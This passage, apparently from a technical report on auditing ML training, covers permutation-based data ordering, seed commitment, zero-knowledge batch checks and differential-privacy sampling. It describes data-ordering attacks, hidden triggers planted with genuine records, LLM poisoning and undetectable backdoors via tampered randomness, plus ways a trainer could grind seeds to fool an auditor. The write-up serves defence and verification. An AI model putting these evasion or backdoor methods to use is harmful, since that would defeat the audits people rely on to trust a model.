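A Feistel network is usually the better choice for a circuit because it has far fewer rounds to prove. But its walks differ in length, and a circuit normally has a fixed size, so the circuit must leave room for long walks. Swap-or-not always takes the same number of rounds.

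The security guarantees for both methods assume that the attacker doesn't have the key. When the seed is public, everyone has the key, including the trainer. Each record still appears exactly once per epoch with any key, but only a fair choice of seed can prevent the trainer from selecting a favourable order.

### Other ways to draw batches

A seed can also fix batches that don't come from a permutation. Sampling with replacement picks each record independently from the whole dataset, like rolling a 12-sided die three times for each toy batch. After four steps, or 12 draws, each record still has a 35% chance of not having been drawn. In a large dataset, one epoch's worth of draws leaves out about 37% of the records.

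Poisson sampling goes through the whole dataset at every step and includes each record with probability b/N. It misses about the same share of a large dataset, and its batches vary in size. In the toy example, batches would contain three records on average, but about one in 32 would be empty.

The 2026 paper *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* covers random allocation, a method between these and a permutation. Random allocation puts each record into a fixed number of randomly chosen steps, independently of the other records. If that number is one per epoch, every record is used exactly once per epoch, as in a permutation, but batch sizes still vary.

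| Sampler | Uses of a record per epoch | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Exactly one | Fixed |
| With replacement | None, one or several | Fixed |
| Poisson | None, one or several | Varies |
| Random allocation, one step per epoch | Exactly one | Varies |

An auditor with the seed can recompute the batches under any of these rules. With a permutation, the auditor can also check for repeated or missing records without the seed, because each record number must appear exactly once per epoch. If a buyer paid for three epochs, each record should have been used exactly three times. Under sampling with replacement or Poisson sampling, repeats and gaps are normal, so the auditor can't conclude anything from them without recomputing the draws.

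In the public mode of Akgül and colleagues' Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the auditor recomputes each batch from the seed and the step number with a cryptographic random number generator. The manifest specifies whether the sampler shuffles and whether it draws with replacement. But the generator alone doesn't ensure that each record is used exactly once per epoch, because the numbers it produces for one step don't depend on what earlier steps drew. Even if every toy batch contained three different records, four independent batches would cover all 12 records in only about one epoch out of 6,300.

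The system's limits on records per category would prevent repeats only if every record were its own category. It's simpler to use the generator to make the key for a permutation and then apply the index formula.

### Why privacy guarantees depend on the sampler

Some trainers promise differential privacy, which limits how much training can reveal about any one record. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. The promise is that for every set S of possible results,

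Pr[result in S, with the record] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result in S, without it] + δ

and the same must hold with the two cases exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

Part of the protection comes from uncertainty about which steps used the record, and that uncertainty depends on the sampler. Poisson sampling makes a separate random draw at every step, so ε is fairly easy to calculate. With a permutation, the batches depend on one another, because a record in the first batch can't be in any other batch of that epoch. A value of ε calculated for one sampler is therefore not valid for the other.

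Trainers often shuffle the data anyway and report the ε calculated for Poisson sampling. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) attributes the preference for shuffling in large systems to efficiency. Chua and colleagues proved that the real ε can be substantially higher than the reported one.

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the gap by attack, training repeatedly with and without a target record and trying to tell the two cases apart. For a small classifier of clothing images with a reported ε of 1.0, they estimated an actual ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, the estimate was 0.96, which does not exceed the reported value. The gaps often appeared only with small batches and a powerful attacker, though a privacy guarantee is supposed to hold in those cases too.

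Shortcuts in shuffling made the leak worse. When the trainer formed the batches first and then shuffled only their order, the true ε was at least 1.00, compared with a reported 0.1. The worst-case limits on combining privacy with accuracy in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) apply to both Poisson sampling and shuffling, up to constant factors.

Publishing the seed lets anyone work out which step used each record, so shuffling no longer adds any privacy. Chua and colleagues show that unshuffled training over E epochs gives the same privacy as adding noise once, at 1/√E of the original scale. A trainer who relies on shuffling for privacy must therefore keep the seed secret and prove the order in zero knowledge.

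### Last batches, mixtures and single passes

Some open training projects document rules close to the index formula. OLMo-core's *data.data_loader* describes the loaders behind the OLMo language models as deterministic. MaxText, another open training framework, includes a sampler that reproduces OLMo's order. According to MaxText's documentation, the software applies one Fisher–Yates shuffle to all the records, keyed by a hash of the seed and the epoch, and then divides the shuffled records among the machines. Anyone who uses OLMo's loader directly must call one function before each epoch and another after it. An honest trainer who forgot either call would get the wrong data order and fail an audit.

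The formula assumes that the batch size divides the number of records evenly. With batches of five, two of the 12 toy records are left over in each epoch. The trainer could drop them, leaving records 9 and 2 unused in the first epoch and records 8 and 5 unused in the second. It could also use them as a smaller batch or carry them over into the next epoch. To carry them over, the trainer numbers places across the whole run. Place g is in epoch e, where e is g/N rounded down, and holds record Pₑ(g mod N). The third batch would then be records 9, 2, 4, 11 and 3. Any of these choices works if the trainer declares it beforehand, but if records are dropped, the auditor can expect each record to appear only at most once per epoch, rather than exactly once.

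Language models usually train on a weighted mixture of sources. If a data loader follows the weights by picking a source at random for each record, the place within that source depends on all the earlier picks. Levanter, another open framework, instead fixes how many records each source contributes to every batch, as described in its *Data Loader Design*. Each source can then have its own permutation and its own version of the index formula.

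The sources finish their epochs at different times. Suppose every batch takes 900 records from a web collection of 900 million and 100 from an encyclopedia of 10 million. By the time the trainer has used each web record once, it has used each encyclopedia record ten times. If these proportions change during training, the rule must include the schedule of changes, because a record's place then depends on how many records earlier batches took from its source.

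If a language model's training stops partway through the first epoch, the auditor can still invert the permutation to find any record's position and check whether it comes before the stopping point. If the toy run stopped after three steps, the declared batches would not include records 4, 9 and 2.

### Buffers, workers and restarts

Large datasets are often stored in files that software reads from front to back. Loaders commonly approximate a full shuffle with a shuffle buffer, which holds perhaps 10,000 records. The loader picks a record from the buffer at random, replaces it with the next one from the file and repeats. A record near the end of the file can't appear early, so the shuffled order stays close to the storage order.

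Activeloop's *shuffling in dataloaders* uses ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, to illustrate the problem. If someone uploads the images class by class, the buffer holds only a few classes at a time. Shuffle buffers are also inconvenient to audit because an auditor has to replay the buffer from the start of the epoch to find one batch.

Levanter's alternative is era shuffling, which cuts the dataset into long blocks and applies a separate permutation within each. The auditor can again compute any position directly. However, records can't leave their block, so a trainer who chooses the numbering before committing to the dataset can still decide which records come early. A permutation of the whole dataset prevents this. Levanter also lets training start while the software is still preparing the data, which is impossible if the trainer must publish the Merkle root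 first.

Training usually runs on many processors at once. In Madsen's loader, the first of four workers takes places 0, 4, 8 and so on, the second takes 1, 5, 9 and so on, and each applies the permutation to its own places, so the workers don't need to communicate. As long as the total batch size stays the same, each step uses the same set of records regardless of the number of workers.

Other loaders give each loading process its own random seed, so the order depends on the number of processes. The Kempner Institute's *Stateful dataloader* warns that changing this number after a restart changes the shuffling, even if the software restores the sampler's saved state. An auditor would need a record of every such change.

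Crashes are unavoidable in long runs, but the index formula can find the right place in the data from the step number alone. Madsen points out that loaders read records in advance so that training never has to wait, and a crash can leave some of those records unused. If the software saved the reading position instead of the training position, the restarted run would skip them.

Trainers sometimes skip batches on purpose, for example when the error jumps. A declared rule can allow this if the trainer publishes each skip when it happens. If the trainer could declare skips afterwards, it could leave out any batch it didn't like.

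## Choosing the seed so that the trainer cannot pick the order

The index formula determines every batch of a run from the training seed, so whoever chooses the seed also chooses the order. This matters because the order alone can change what a model learns.

### What the order can do to a model

Take two batches, A and B, and starting weights W. Whichever batch comes second, the trainer computes its gradient at weights that the first has already moved. If η is small, the results are approximately

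A then B: W − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

B then A: W − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients at W, and the matrices H_A and H_B describe how each gradient changes with the weights. The two results differ only in the last term. That difference is tiny for one pair of steps, but a run contains many pairs.

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) derived the general form of this expansion and tested how much damage an attacker could do by manipulating the order of the training data. They trained two image classifiers and a news classifier on genuine records with correct labels. The table gives each model's best test accuracy, in percent, across several manipulated orders.

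| Dataset | Normal training | Same batches in a different order | Records regrouped into different batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 90.5 | 78.2–79.7 | 26.1–31.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 75.6 | 51.5–54.0 | 18.0–31.4 |
| AG News (articles) | 90.9 | 90.4–91.8 | 56.5–89.2 |

The figures in the last column come from the first epoch, when the attacker was still only collecting data. Once the regrouping began, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. Reordering whole batches had almost no effect on the news classifier.

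Shumailov and colleagues also planted a hidden trigger in an image classifier using only genuine records. The trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 68% when the attacker could not, compared with 99% for a conventional attack with altered images. A permutation rule already blocks two of their four types of attack, because those two omit or repeat records.

A much smaller reordering had a much smaller effect. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) moved 100 chosen images to the front of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. They ran each setting only once, and moving 50 images did less harm than moving 20, so some of the difference may be chance.

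Order matters for language models too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes fine-tuning runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with harmful records mixed into the data. The attack worked best when these records were spread evenly through the run, and it failed almost completely when enough clean data followed them. A fair shuffle therefore does not stop poisoned data and may help the attack by spreading the harmful records out. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues likewise say that ZkAudit protects against manipulated order but not against manipulated data.

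The attackers in the ordering experiments could put any record anywhere, but a trainer who must use a seed can only try different seeds and look at the resulting orders. The chance that a random order of 60,000 digits begins with one particular set of 100 is about 1 in 10³²⁰, so nobody could reproduce the order of Li and colleagues this way. A trainer could still achieve less demanding goals by trying seeds.

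### How repeated tries defeat a random order

Suppose a client pays for training on a dataset that includes six documents the trainer would rather not use, each a single record. The run will stop 90% of the way through its first epoch. In a random order, each document has a 10% chance of landing in the unused part, so the chance that all six do is about one in a million. The trainer can find each document's position by inverting the permutation, so testing a seed takes six short calculations and no training.

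If a fraction q of seeds gives an order the trainer wants, the probability of finding at least one in G tries is

1 − (1 − q)^G ≈ 1 − e^(−qG)

For q = 10⁻⁶, a trainer has about a 63% chance of succeeding within a million tries and a 99% chance within 4.6 million. The toy dataset's 12 records can be divided among the four steps of an epoch in 369,600 ways, so a trainer could get exactly the batches it wanted after about 370,000 tries on average.

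If the trainer wants the finished model to have some property, such as a high benchmark score, testing each seed requires a training run. But q may be much larger. If one seed in ten gives the desired score, ten runs have a 65% chance of finding one.

Asking the trainer to commit to a seed of its own choice doesn't stop it from influencing the order, because it can test a million seeds in private and commit to the best one. The commitment only prevents the trainer from changing the seed after this search. The auditor can't detect the search by inspecting the seed, because a selected seed looks as random as any other. The trainer's influence over the order depends on how many seeds it was able to try.

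### Why the dataset must come first

A trainer who knows the seed before committing to the dataset can choose the training order without searching. The first epoch of the toy run begins with records 7, 0 and 5. If the trainer wants three particular texts in the first batch, they can number them 7, 0 and 5 before building the Merkle tree. Every later proof of membership and order will still pass.

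Choi and colleagues give another reason to keep the order unknown until the trainer has fixed the data. A trainer who knows what the weights will be at a certain step can make up records whose gradients push those weights in a chosen direction. A trainer who doesn't yet know the order can't predict what the weights will be when each record is used. They know of no way to construct records that would have the intended effect regardless of the order.

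Before seeing the seed, the trainer must also fix everything else that affects the batches, including the batch size, the mixture of sources and the treatment of leftover records. If it could choose among 1,000 batch sizes after seeing the seed, it would have 1,000 tries at getting batches it preferred.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose publishing a single hash covering the dataset root, the starting weights and a private specification of the training procedure, which includes the shuffling seed. The hash commits the trainer to all three, but the trainer writes the specification, and the design has no rule for choosing the seed. The trainer can therefore choose the seed first and then number the records so that the shuffle produces a chosen order. To prevent this, the specification could replace the seed with a rule for computing it, such as hashing the published commitment together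 with a random value that a named public source will release the next day.

### Getting the seed from someone else

A public randomness beacon is a service that publishes random values on a schedule. Nobody should be able to predict a value before its release, and anyone can check it afterwards. In the basic version of ZkAudit, the trainer posts its sorted commitments to the data and then uses a source of this kind to set the order. If C is the trainer's commitment to the dataset and settings, and v is the beacon value, the seed can be

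s = H("training seed" ‖ C ‖ v)

The auditor has to trust that the beacon's operators didn't choose v to suit the trainer or reveal it early. Hashing together values from several independent beacons reduces that risk. The trainer must name the exact release in advance, because a beacon that publishes every minute would otherwise give it 1,440 values a day to choose from. The auditor also needs to see every commitment the trainer posts before the release, because a trainer that posts several can use whichever one gives the order it prefers.

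The trainer and auditor can produce the seed together instead of using a beacon. The trainer picks a random number r_T and publishes a salted hash of it along with C. The auditor replies with its own random number r_A, and the seed is H(C ‖ r_T ‖ r_A). The trainer can't adapt r_T to the auditor's number, and the auditor can't see r_T when choosing r_A, so one honest party is enough to make the seed random. However, the trainer learns the seed first and could abandon the run if it dislikes the result. The auditor should count an abandoned run as a used try, whatever reason the trainer gives.

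The trainer can also keep a shared seed secret by proving in zero knowledge that it derived the order from the committed number, without revealing r_T. This helps trainers who rely on shuffling for privacy. The main weakness is that the trainer and auditor could choose the seed together, so the procedure won't convince an outsider who trusts neither of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) suggests having several servers generate the randomness jointly, which is safe as long as at least one is honest.

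A verifiable random function (VRF) is a keyed function whose outputs come with proofs. The holder of the secret key publishes a matching public key. For each input, only one output has a valid proof, and nobody without the secret key can predict it. If the trainer holds the secret key, it can still make repeated tries by privately computing outputs for many versions of the dataset. It is better for the auditor to hold the secret key and publish the public key before the trainer posts C. The trainer then has to ask for the output on C, and the auditor can count the requests or refuse a second one. The auditor can't choose the output, because only one is valid for C. If the auditor gives the trainer the secret key, the trainer can again make repeated tries in private.

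### Deriving the seed from the dataset root

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues offer an alternative for ZkAudit that computes the seed from a Merkle root and requires no outside source of randomness. The trainer builds a Merkle tree over the committed data, uses its root as random bits, and hashes the root repeatedly to get more bits if needed.

Their security argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns an independent random output for each new input and the same output for a repeated one. The trainer can't know the root before fixing the data, and changing any record gives an unrelated root. They conclude that, under this assumption, the root can safely set the order of the data.

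The argument shows that every dataset gets a random order, but it doesn't rule out that the trainer tried several datasets. Changing one salt, or adding a space to the end of one document, gives a new root and a new seed. In an ordinary Merkle tree, each try takes about log₂ N hashes, or 31 for a billion records, so an ordinary computer can make a million tries quickly.

ZkAudit's sorted list makes each try take more computation, because a changed commitment usually moves to a new position and shifts many of the others. The trainer can limit the work by changing a record near the end of the list and keeping only versions that stay near the end. This takes roughly 2√N hashes per try, or about 63,000 for a billion records, so a million tries are still feasible.

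The random-oracle argument rules out orders that are rare enough. If a random seed gives an order the trainer wants with probability q, the trainer's chance of success after G tries is at most about Gq. That is negligible for placing 100 chosen records at the front, but not for leaving out six documents.

Something else has to limit the number of tries. Deriving the seed from the root with a deliberately slow function would help a little. If each derivation took a minute, a million tries would take almost two years on one machine, but only about 17 hours on 1,000. In outsourced training, the client can build the tree itself, so the trainer has no salts or spaces to change. Otherwise, the seed should combine the root with a beacon value or a contribution from the auditor.

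### The seed rule of Choi and colleagues

Choi and colleagues also derive the seed from the data, but they deliberately leave room for more than one try:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the records in their initial order, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed goes into two public generators, one that produces the starting weights and one that produces the data order. The trainer can hold the records at the end of the order out of training as a validation set, so it can't choose that set directly either.

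The auditor needs only the hashes of the records to recompute the seed. It can then check the starting weights directly and use a statistical test based on memorisation to see whether training followed the order.

The 32-bit number gives the trainer about 4.3 billion tries before changing any data. With that many tries, the trainer has an almost 99% chance of finding an order that only one seed in a billion gives. Each try also takes little compute, because with a function such as SHA-256 the trainer can process the long list of record hashes once and then vary only the ending.

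This weakness matters less for Choi and colleagues' purpose, which was to stop a trainer from finding a second dataset that would, with honest training, lead to the same final weights. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different order, and for a large dataset, an order that happens to give the same weights is far too rare to find in billions of tries. To also prevent the trainer from choosing a favourable order, r should come from a beacon or the auditor, with a new value for each declared experiment.

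When data arrives in portions, the trainer can compute a new seed for each portion, as long as each portion has too many possible orders for the trainer to search through. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because those attempts don't exist when the trainer would have to commit to them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing instead to the random seeds used to generate the attempts, so that the trainer can prove that the model produced those attempts.

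### Starting weights and dropout

Training usually begins from random weights, and a trainer who chooses those weights has much more freedom than one who chooses only the order of the data. Choi and colleagues note that statistical tests of randomness are too loose to stop a trainer from starting close to the weights they want to end with.

They argue informally that a starting point derived from the seed would make such an attack infeasible. In a layer of b units, the trainer can rearrange the units, together with their connections, in b! ways without changing what the network computes. A random start is equally likely to lead to any of these arrangements. If the arrangements lie far apart, the chance that training ends near one chosen in advance is at most 1 in b!, which is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁸ for 100 units. But the arrangements are not always far apart, and the argument fails completely for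 simple linear models, where almost any start can lead to the same result.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer who runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data can also plant a backdoor by tampering only with the randomness. A backdoor is a hidden way to change the model's answer by slightly altering its input. Even an auditor who has the model's weights, the training data and the random values can't feasibly detect it, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers two simple kinds of model with a layer of random features, not large language models.

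*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds one of these backdoors with ordinary numerical software. Its statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. A limited set of tests can't establish that a backdoor is undetectable, but the experiment shows that planting one doesn't require special cryptographic tools.

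Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite Goldwasser and colleagues as the source of the ordering attacks that ZkAudit prevents, but Goldwasser and colleagues' construction changes the initial random values, not the order of the data. The auditor therefore has to check how the trainer produced the starting weights, because testing whether they look random isn't enough. If the trainer must generate all the weights from a short seed using a fixed public generator, it can't insert specially crafted numbers without finding a seed that produces them. For fine-tuning, the auditor can instead compare the hash of the starting weights with that of the declared base model.

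Many models also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. If the trainer could choose these units, it could switch off an entire layer for one batch. The batch would then have no effect on that layer's weights, even though the trainer used the right records at the right time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require the trainer to declare every source of randomness, including dropout, random changes to the data and random rounding. Each gets its own label when the trainer derives values from the seed:

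order key for epoch e = PRF(s, "order", e)

starting weights = G(PRF(s, "weights"))

dropout key for step t = PRF(s, "dropout", t)

Here G is the public generator. The labels keep the different uses independent, and the step number lets the auditor recompute the dropout for one step without replaying the earlier ones. If the trainer adds noise for differential privacy, the key for that noise must stay secret, because anyone who knows it could subtract the noise.

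### The sequence of commitments

With a public beacon, the trainer and auditor should proceed in this order:

1. The trainer declares a new run in a public log that it can't rewrite.
2. It posts one commitment to the dataset root, the number of records, all training settings and the rules for deriving random values. The commitment also names the future beacon release.
3. The beacon publishes its value after the log has recorded the commitment.
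4. The trainer computes the seed and commits to the starting weights derived from it, or to the declared base model.
5. Training begins, and the trainer commits to its records of each step.

If the auditor contributes to the seed instead, the trainer adds the salted hash of r_T to its commitment in the second step, and the auditor sends r_A in the third. The audit seed, which later determines the training steps to check, must come from a separate source because the trainer knows the training seed throughout the run.

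A trainer can still abandon a run after seeing its seed and declare another run. Resuming after a crash is harmless if the trainer keeps the same seed, but every restart with a new seed gives it another chance to get the order it wants. If one seed in a million produces that order, a trainer that declares ten runs has about a 0.001% chance of getting it. The auditor can calculate this probability only if the log includes the runs that never produced a model.

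## Checking one batch inside a circuit

Once the trainer has fixed the dataset, the seed and the order, an auditor who is allowed to see the data can check a batch directly. The auditor works out which positions the batch should come from, asks for those records and their Merkle paths, and hashes them. If the records must stay secret, the trainer runs the same check inside a circuit and sends the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that it passed.

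### The batch check as an algorithm

The auditor sees the public inputs: the dataset root R, a commitment to the training seed, the epoch e, the step t and a commitment to the batch, c_B. The private inputs are the seed s, the b records in the batch, their salts and their Merkle paths. The circuit does the following:

1. Check that s matches the commitment to the seed, and compute the epoch key Kₑ = PRF(s, e).
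2. For each slot j from 0 to b − 1, compute the position i = Pₑ(t·b + j).
3. Hash the slot's record with its salt to get a leaf.
4. Follow the slot's path up the tree, using the bits of i to decide which hash goes on the left.
5. Require the result to equal R.
6. Add the leaf to the batch list and go on to the next slot.
7. After the last slot, require the hash of the batch list to equal c_B.

The trainer publishes c_B in its record of the step during training. The proof of the weight update will use the same value, so the trainer cannot prove the order of one batch and the gradient of another. Line 4 must take i from line 2, because the check would prove only membership if the circuit accepted any position the trainer supplied.

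A circuit contains the same equations whatever the input, so it can't skip a line or repeat one as often as needed. Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, a system for proving that search results came from a committed database, show how to express a choice between two values x₀ and x₁. The trainer supplies a private number v, and two equations fix the outcome:

v(v − 1) = 0

y = (1 − v)·x₀ + v·x₁

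The first equation allows only 0 or 1 for v, and the second sets y to x₀ or x₁ accordingly. Line 4 can use equations like these at each level of the tree to put the two hashes in the right order.

Line 2 must also allow for long cycle-walks, so the circuit computes a fixed number of evaluations and selects the first result that is in range. With a billion records and 30-bit numbers, about 7% of outputs are out of range. If the circuit allows 12 evaluations, the chance that some record in an epoch needs a thirteenth is roughly 1 in 90,000.

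### The check on a toy batch

The first batch of the toy dataset's second epoch has e = 1 and t = 0, and the Feistel network prescribes records 4, 11 and 3. The trainer supplies these paths in the 16-leaf tree:

| Slot | Position from line 2 | Path, from the bottom up | Side of each supplied hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (0100) | L₅, N(6–7), N(0–3), N(8–15) | right, right, left, right |
| 1 | 15, then 11 (1011) | L₁₀, N(8–9), N(12–15), N(0–7) | left, left, right, left |
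| 2 | 3 (0011) | L₂, N(0–1), N(4–7), N(8–15) | left, left, right, right |

All three calculations end at N(0–15), which is R, so line 5 holds each time. Line 7 then compares H(L₄ ‖ L₁₁ ‖ L₃) with c_B.

Now suppose that the trainer used a different batch and gives that batch to the circuit:

| Batch | Where the check fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4, an outside text, 3 | Line 5, slot 1 | No path leads from the outside text to R |
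| 4, 4, 3 | Line 5, slot 1 | Record 4 is in the dataset, but not at position 11 |
| 11, 4, 3 | Line 5, slot 0 | Record 11 is not at position 4 |

The trainer could instead give the circuit the prescribed batch. Line 5 would hold in every slot, but line 7 would fail because the trainer made c_B from different leaves. The remaining option is to commit to the prescribed batch during training but compute the update from a different batch, which only a proof of the gradient can detect.

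Reordering records within a batch is the least serious of the three changes. The gradient is an average over the batch, so order affects it only through rounding and any randomness tied to a record's position in the batch, such as dropout.

### Public and private sampling

If the seed is public, the auditor can run the first two lines without the trainer and supply the positions as public inputs. Akgül and colleagues call this public sampling. It makes the circuit smaller and lets anyone repeat the calculation. In private sampling, the trainer keeps the positions hidden and proves in zero knowledge that it knows positions and paths leading to the root.

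Public positions can reveal information about training even when the records stay secret. If records from the same source have neighbouring positions, an observer can see how the trainer mixed its sources over time. Anyone who learns a record's position can also see when training used it.

Hiding the positions added little overhead in Akgül and colleagues' experiments. It raised the time to prove a step from 16.8 to 17.9 seconds and the proof size from 220 to 238 kilobytes. Each batch had 64 records from a dataset of 200,000, so the paths needed only about 1,150 hashes per step.

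They also trained an adversary to guess from the proofs whether a given record was in a hidden batch, and it did no better than chance. This test can detect only leaks that the adversary could learn to use, so the proof system's zero-knowledge property is a stronger reason to expect secrecy.

Private sampling as they describe it gives weaker assurance about order. The random number generator's seed is a private input, and the public values they list include no separate commitment to it, so a trainer could try many seeds and keep whichever produced the batches it wanted. The algorithm above prevents this by making a commitment to the seed a public input, provided the trainer could not choose the seed.

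Outsiders can't replay a run whose positions are hidden. Akgül and colleagues suggest mixing hidden and public epochs, for example by making every tenth epoch public. If each epoch has its own key, the trainer could reveal Kₑ for one epoch and prove that it came from the committed seed, while keeping the order of the other epochs secret. An auditor who relies on these replays should choose the epochs after training, because a trainer who knows them in advance can follow the rules in those epochs alone.

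### Limits on categories of data

Akgül and colleagues also let the trainer prove that an epoch stayed within a quota for each category of data, such as medical texts, without showing which records it used. The condition is

Σ M·uₜ ≤ γ

where the sum runs over all the steps in the epoch. The list uₜ has one entry for each record in the dataset, which is 1 if step t used the record and 0 if it didn't. The table M has a row for each category and a column for each record, with a 1 where the record belongs to the category. M·uₜ therefore counts the batch's records in each category, and γ lists the limits.

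Suppose toy records 8 to 11 are medical and the limit is two per epoch. In the second epoch, the first batch contains medical record 11 and the second contains medical record 10. The third contains record 9, which brings the total to three, so the trainer can't produce a valid proof for that epoch.

With a permutation, however, a full epoch always uses all four medical records, so it always meets a limit of four or more and can never meet a lower one. Quotas are therefore informative only when training can leave records out or repeat them, as in a partial epoch, a weighted mixture or sampling with replacement.

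If records are sampled with replacement, one drawn twice in the same batch would count only once, because the entries of uₜ are only 0 or 1. A counter for each category, increased by one for every matching slot, would count both draws. The circuit would also not need a list with a billion entries at every step.

Akgül and colleagues tested per-epoch limits ranging from 300 synthetic sensor records to 12,000 general instructions, including a limit of 600 medical texts. They found no violations, which mainly shows that an honest sampler kept to the limits. In a simulated audit, checking a 5% cap on medical records took less than 200 milliseconds. As with licences, a trainer can still get around the cap with false metadata.

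### What the hashes cost

Hash functions process data in blocks, and processing one block is called a compression. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a compression takes about 75 constraints with Poseidon and 7,500 with SHA-256. In *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, Ivezic (2026) explains why SHA-256 needs more. SHA-256 shifts and combines individual bits, so a circuit that works with large numbers has to split each number into bits and constrain every bit. Poseidon only adds and multiplies numbers in the field that the proof system already uses.

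Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also give about 1,500 constraints for a Poseidon path of 30 levels, but 30 levels at 75 constraints each would take 2,250. The lower figure would fit a path of 20 levels, the depth they use for SHA-256. The calculation here uses their figures for single compressions.

This example uses a batch of 2,048 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, from a tree with 2³⁰ leaves. It assumes that a Poseidon compression takes in eight tokens and a SHA-256 compression takes in 16 four-byte tokens. Standard SHA-256 needs two compressions at each level of the tree because two child hashes fill a 64-byte block, so the prefix and padding need a second block. The proving times assume, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do, that one graphics processor (GPU) can prove a million constraints per second.

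| | Poseidon | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressions to hash one record | 512 | 257 |
| Compressions for its path | 30 | 60 |
| Compressions for the batch | 1.11 million | 0.65 million |
| Constraints for the batch | 83 million | 4.9 billion |
| Proving time on one GPU | 83 seconds | 81 minutes |

About 94% of the Poseidon constraints come from hashing the text, and the paths account for only 4.6 million. The table leaves out the batch commitment, the Poseidon salts and the ordering of each pair of hashes, which all add few constraints. It also leaves out the permutation, which the circuit has to compute only in private sampling. If each of 16 Feistel rounds uses one Poseidon compression, evaluating the permutation once per record adds 2.5 million constraints to the batch. Allowing for up to 12 evaluations per record adds 29 million.

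The batch check is much smaller than a proof of the training computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a sampled proof of one full training step takes 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints for a model with 405 billion weights. That is about 310,000 times as many as the batch check needs with Poseidon and 5,300 times as many as it needs with SHA-256.

The true share would be smaller still. The estimate is for a proof that covers 2,048 tokens and checks only a random sample of the entries in each large calculation. This batch has 8.4 million tokens, and a sampled proof for all of them would need more constraints, because each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens.

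These figures suggest that a trainer could prove membership and order at every step, even if it can afford to prove only a few updates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour and a proving speed that they concede may be optimistic. On those assumptions, checking every batch in a 100,000-step run would cost about $4,600 with Poseidon or $270,000 with SHA-256, and proving one sampled full step would cost about $14,000. All these amounts also depend on estimated constraint counts.

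The gap between the two hash functions also depends on the proof system. Some newer systems work directly with bits, which makes SHA-256 much easier to prove. *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) reports proving 401,000 SHA-256 hashes per second on a laptop. If each hash is one compression and linking the hashes into paths adds little work, proving the SHA-256 batch would take less than two seconds. Ivezic cautions that a similar prototype handles only batches of one fixed computation and that its developers advise against using it in production. The gradient proof may also need a different kind of arithmetic, in which case both proof systems must be able to compute c_B.

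### Checking a whole epoch at once

The trainer can also prove that an epoch used every position exactly once, without following a separate path for each record. It first commits to the list of positions in the order it used them, u₀ to u_(N−1). The circuit then checks one equation at a random number α:

(α − u₀)(α − u₁) … (α − u_(N−1)) = (α − 0)(α − 1) … (α − (N − 1))

If the trainer used each position once, the two sides have the same factors in a different order, so they are equal for every α. If it repeated one position and left out another, the two sides are different polynomials in α and agree for at most N − 1 values of α. The soundness error is therefore at most (N − 1) divided by the size of the field.

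We can check the toy epoch with arithmetic modulo 101. At α = 20, the right side is 20 · 19 · … · 9, which leaves a remainder of 28. The second epoch's order also gives 28. If the trainer used record 3 again in place of record 8, the factor 12 would become 17 and the left side would be 6, so the check would fail. The trainer would go undetected at only 11 of the 101 possible values of α.

For a billion records, a 31-bit field would allow an error probability of almost one half. Proof systems with small fields can instead draw α from a larger extension field, and with 124 bits the error probability is below one in 10²⁸. The trainer must also commit to its list before learning α, or it could search for a false list that gives the right product. The proof system can derive α by hashing the commitment.

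Qiu and colleagues count 4L − 2 arithmetic operations to compare two lists of length L this way, or about four per record. The equation proves that every position appeared exactly once, but it doesn't check the agreed order, because the product is the same in any order. The first epoch's order also gives 28, and so would an order that put the records the trainer preferred first.

It also doesn't cover what is at each position. To include that, the circuit can combine the position and the leaf hash into one number, such as i + β · leaf for a random β, and compare those numbers instead. It then has to confirm that the leaves belong to the committed dataset. Because the circuit has all the leaves, it can rebuild the whole tree with about one compression per record, instead of the 30 per record that separate paths would need. Qiu and colleagues avoid separate paths in the same way when they open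 a complete list.

The circuit can check the order too if the agreed rule sorts the records by pseudorandom keys. The trainer sorts the list outside the circuit. The circuit then computes each record's key, uses the product to confirm that the trainer's list contains the same records and keys, and checks that each key is larger than the one before. This rule is impractical for checking a single batch but works well for an epoch. Qiu and colleagues select search results in a similar way. Together with a related shortcut for reading tables, this made proving up to 22 times faster than doing the same work directly in the circuit.

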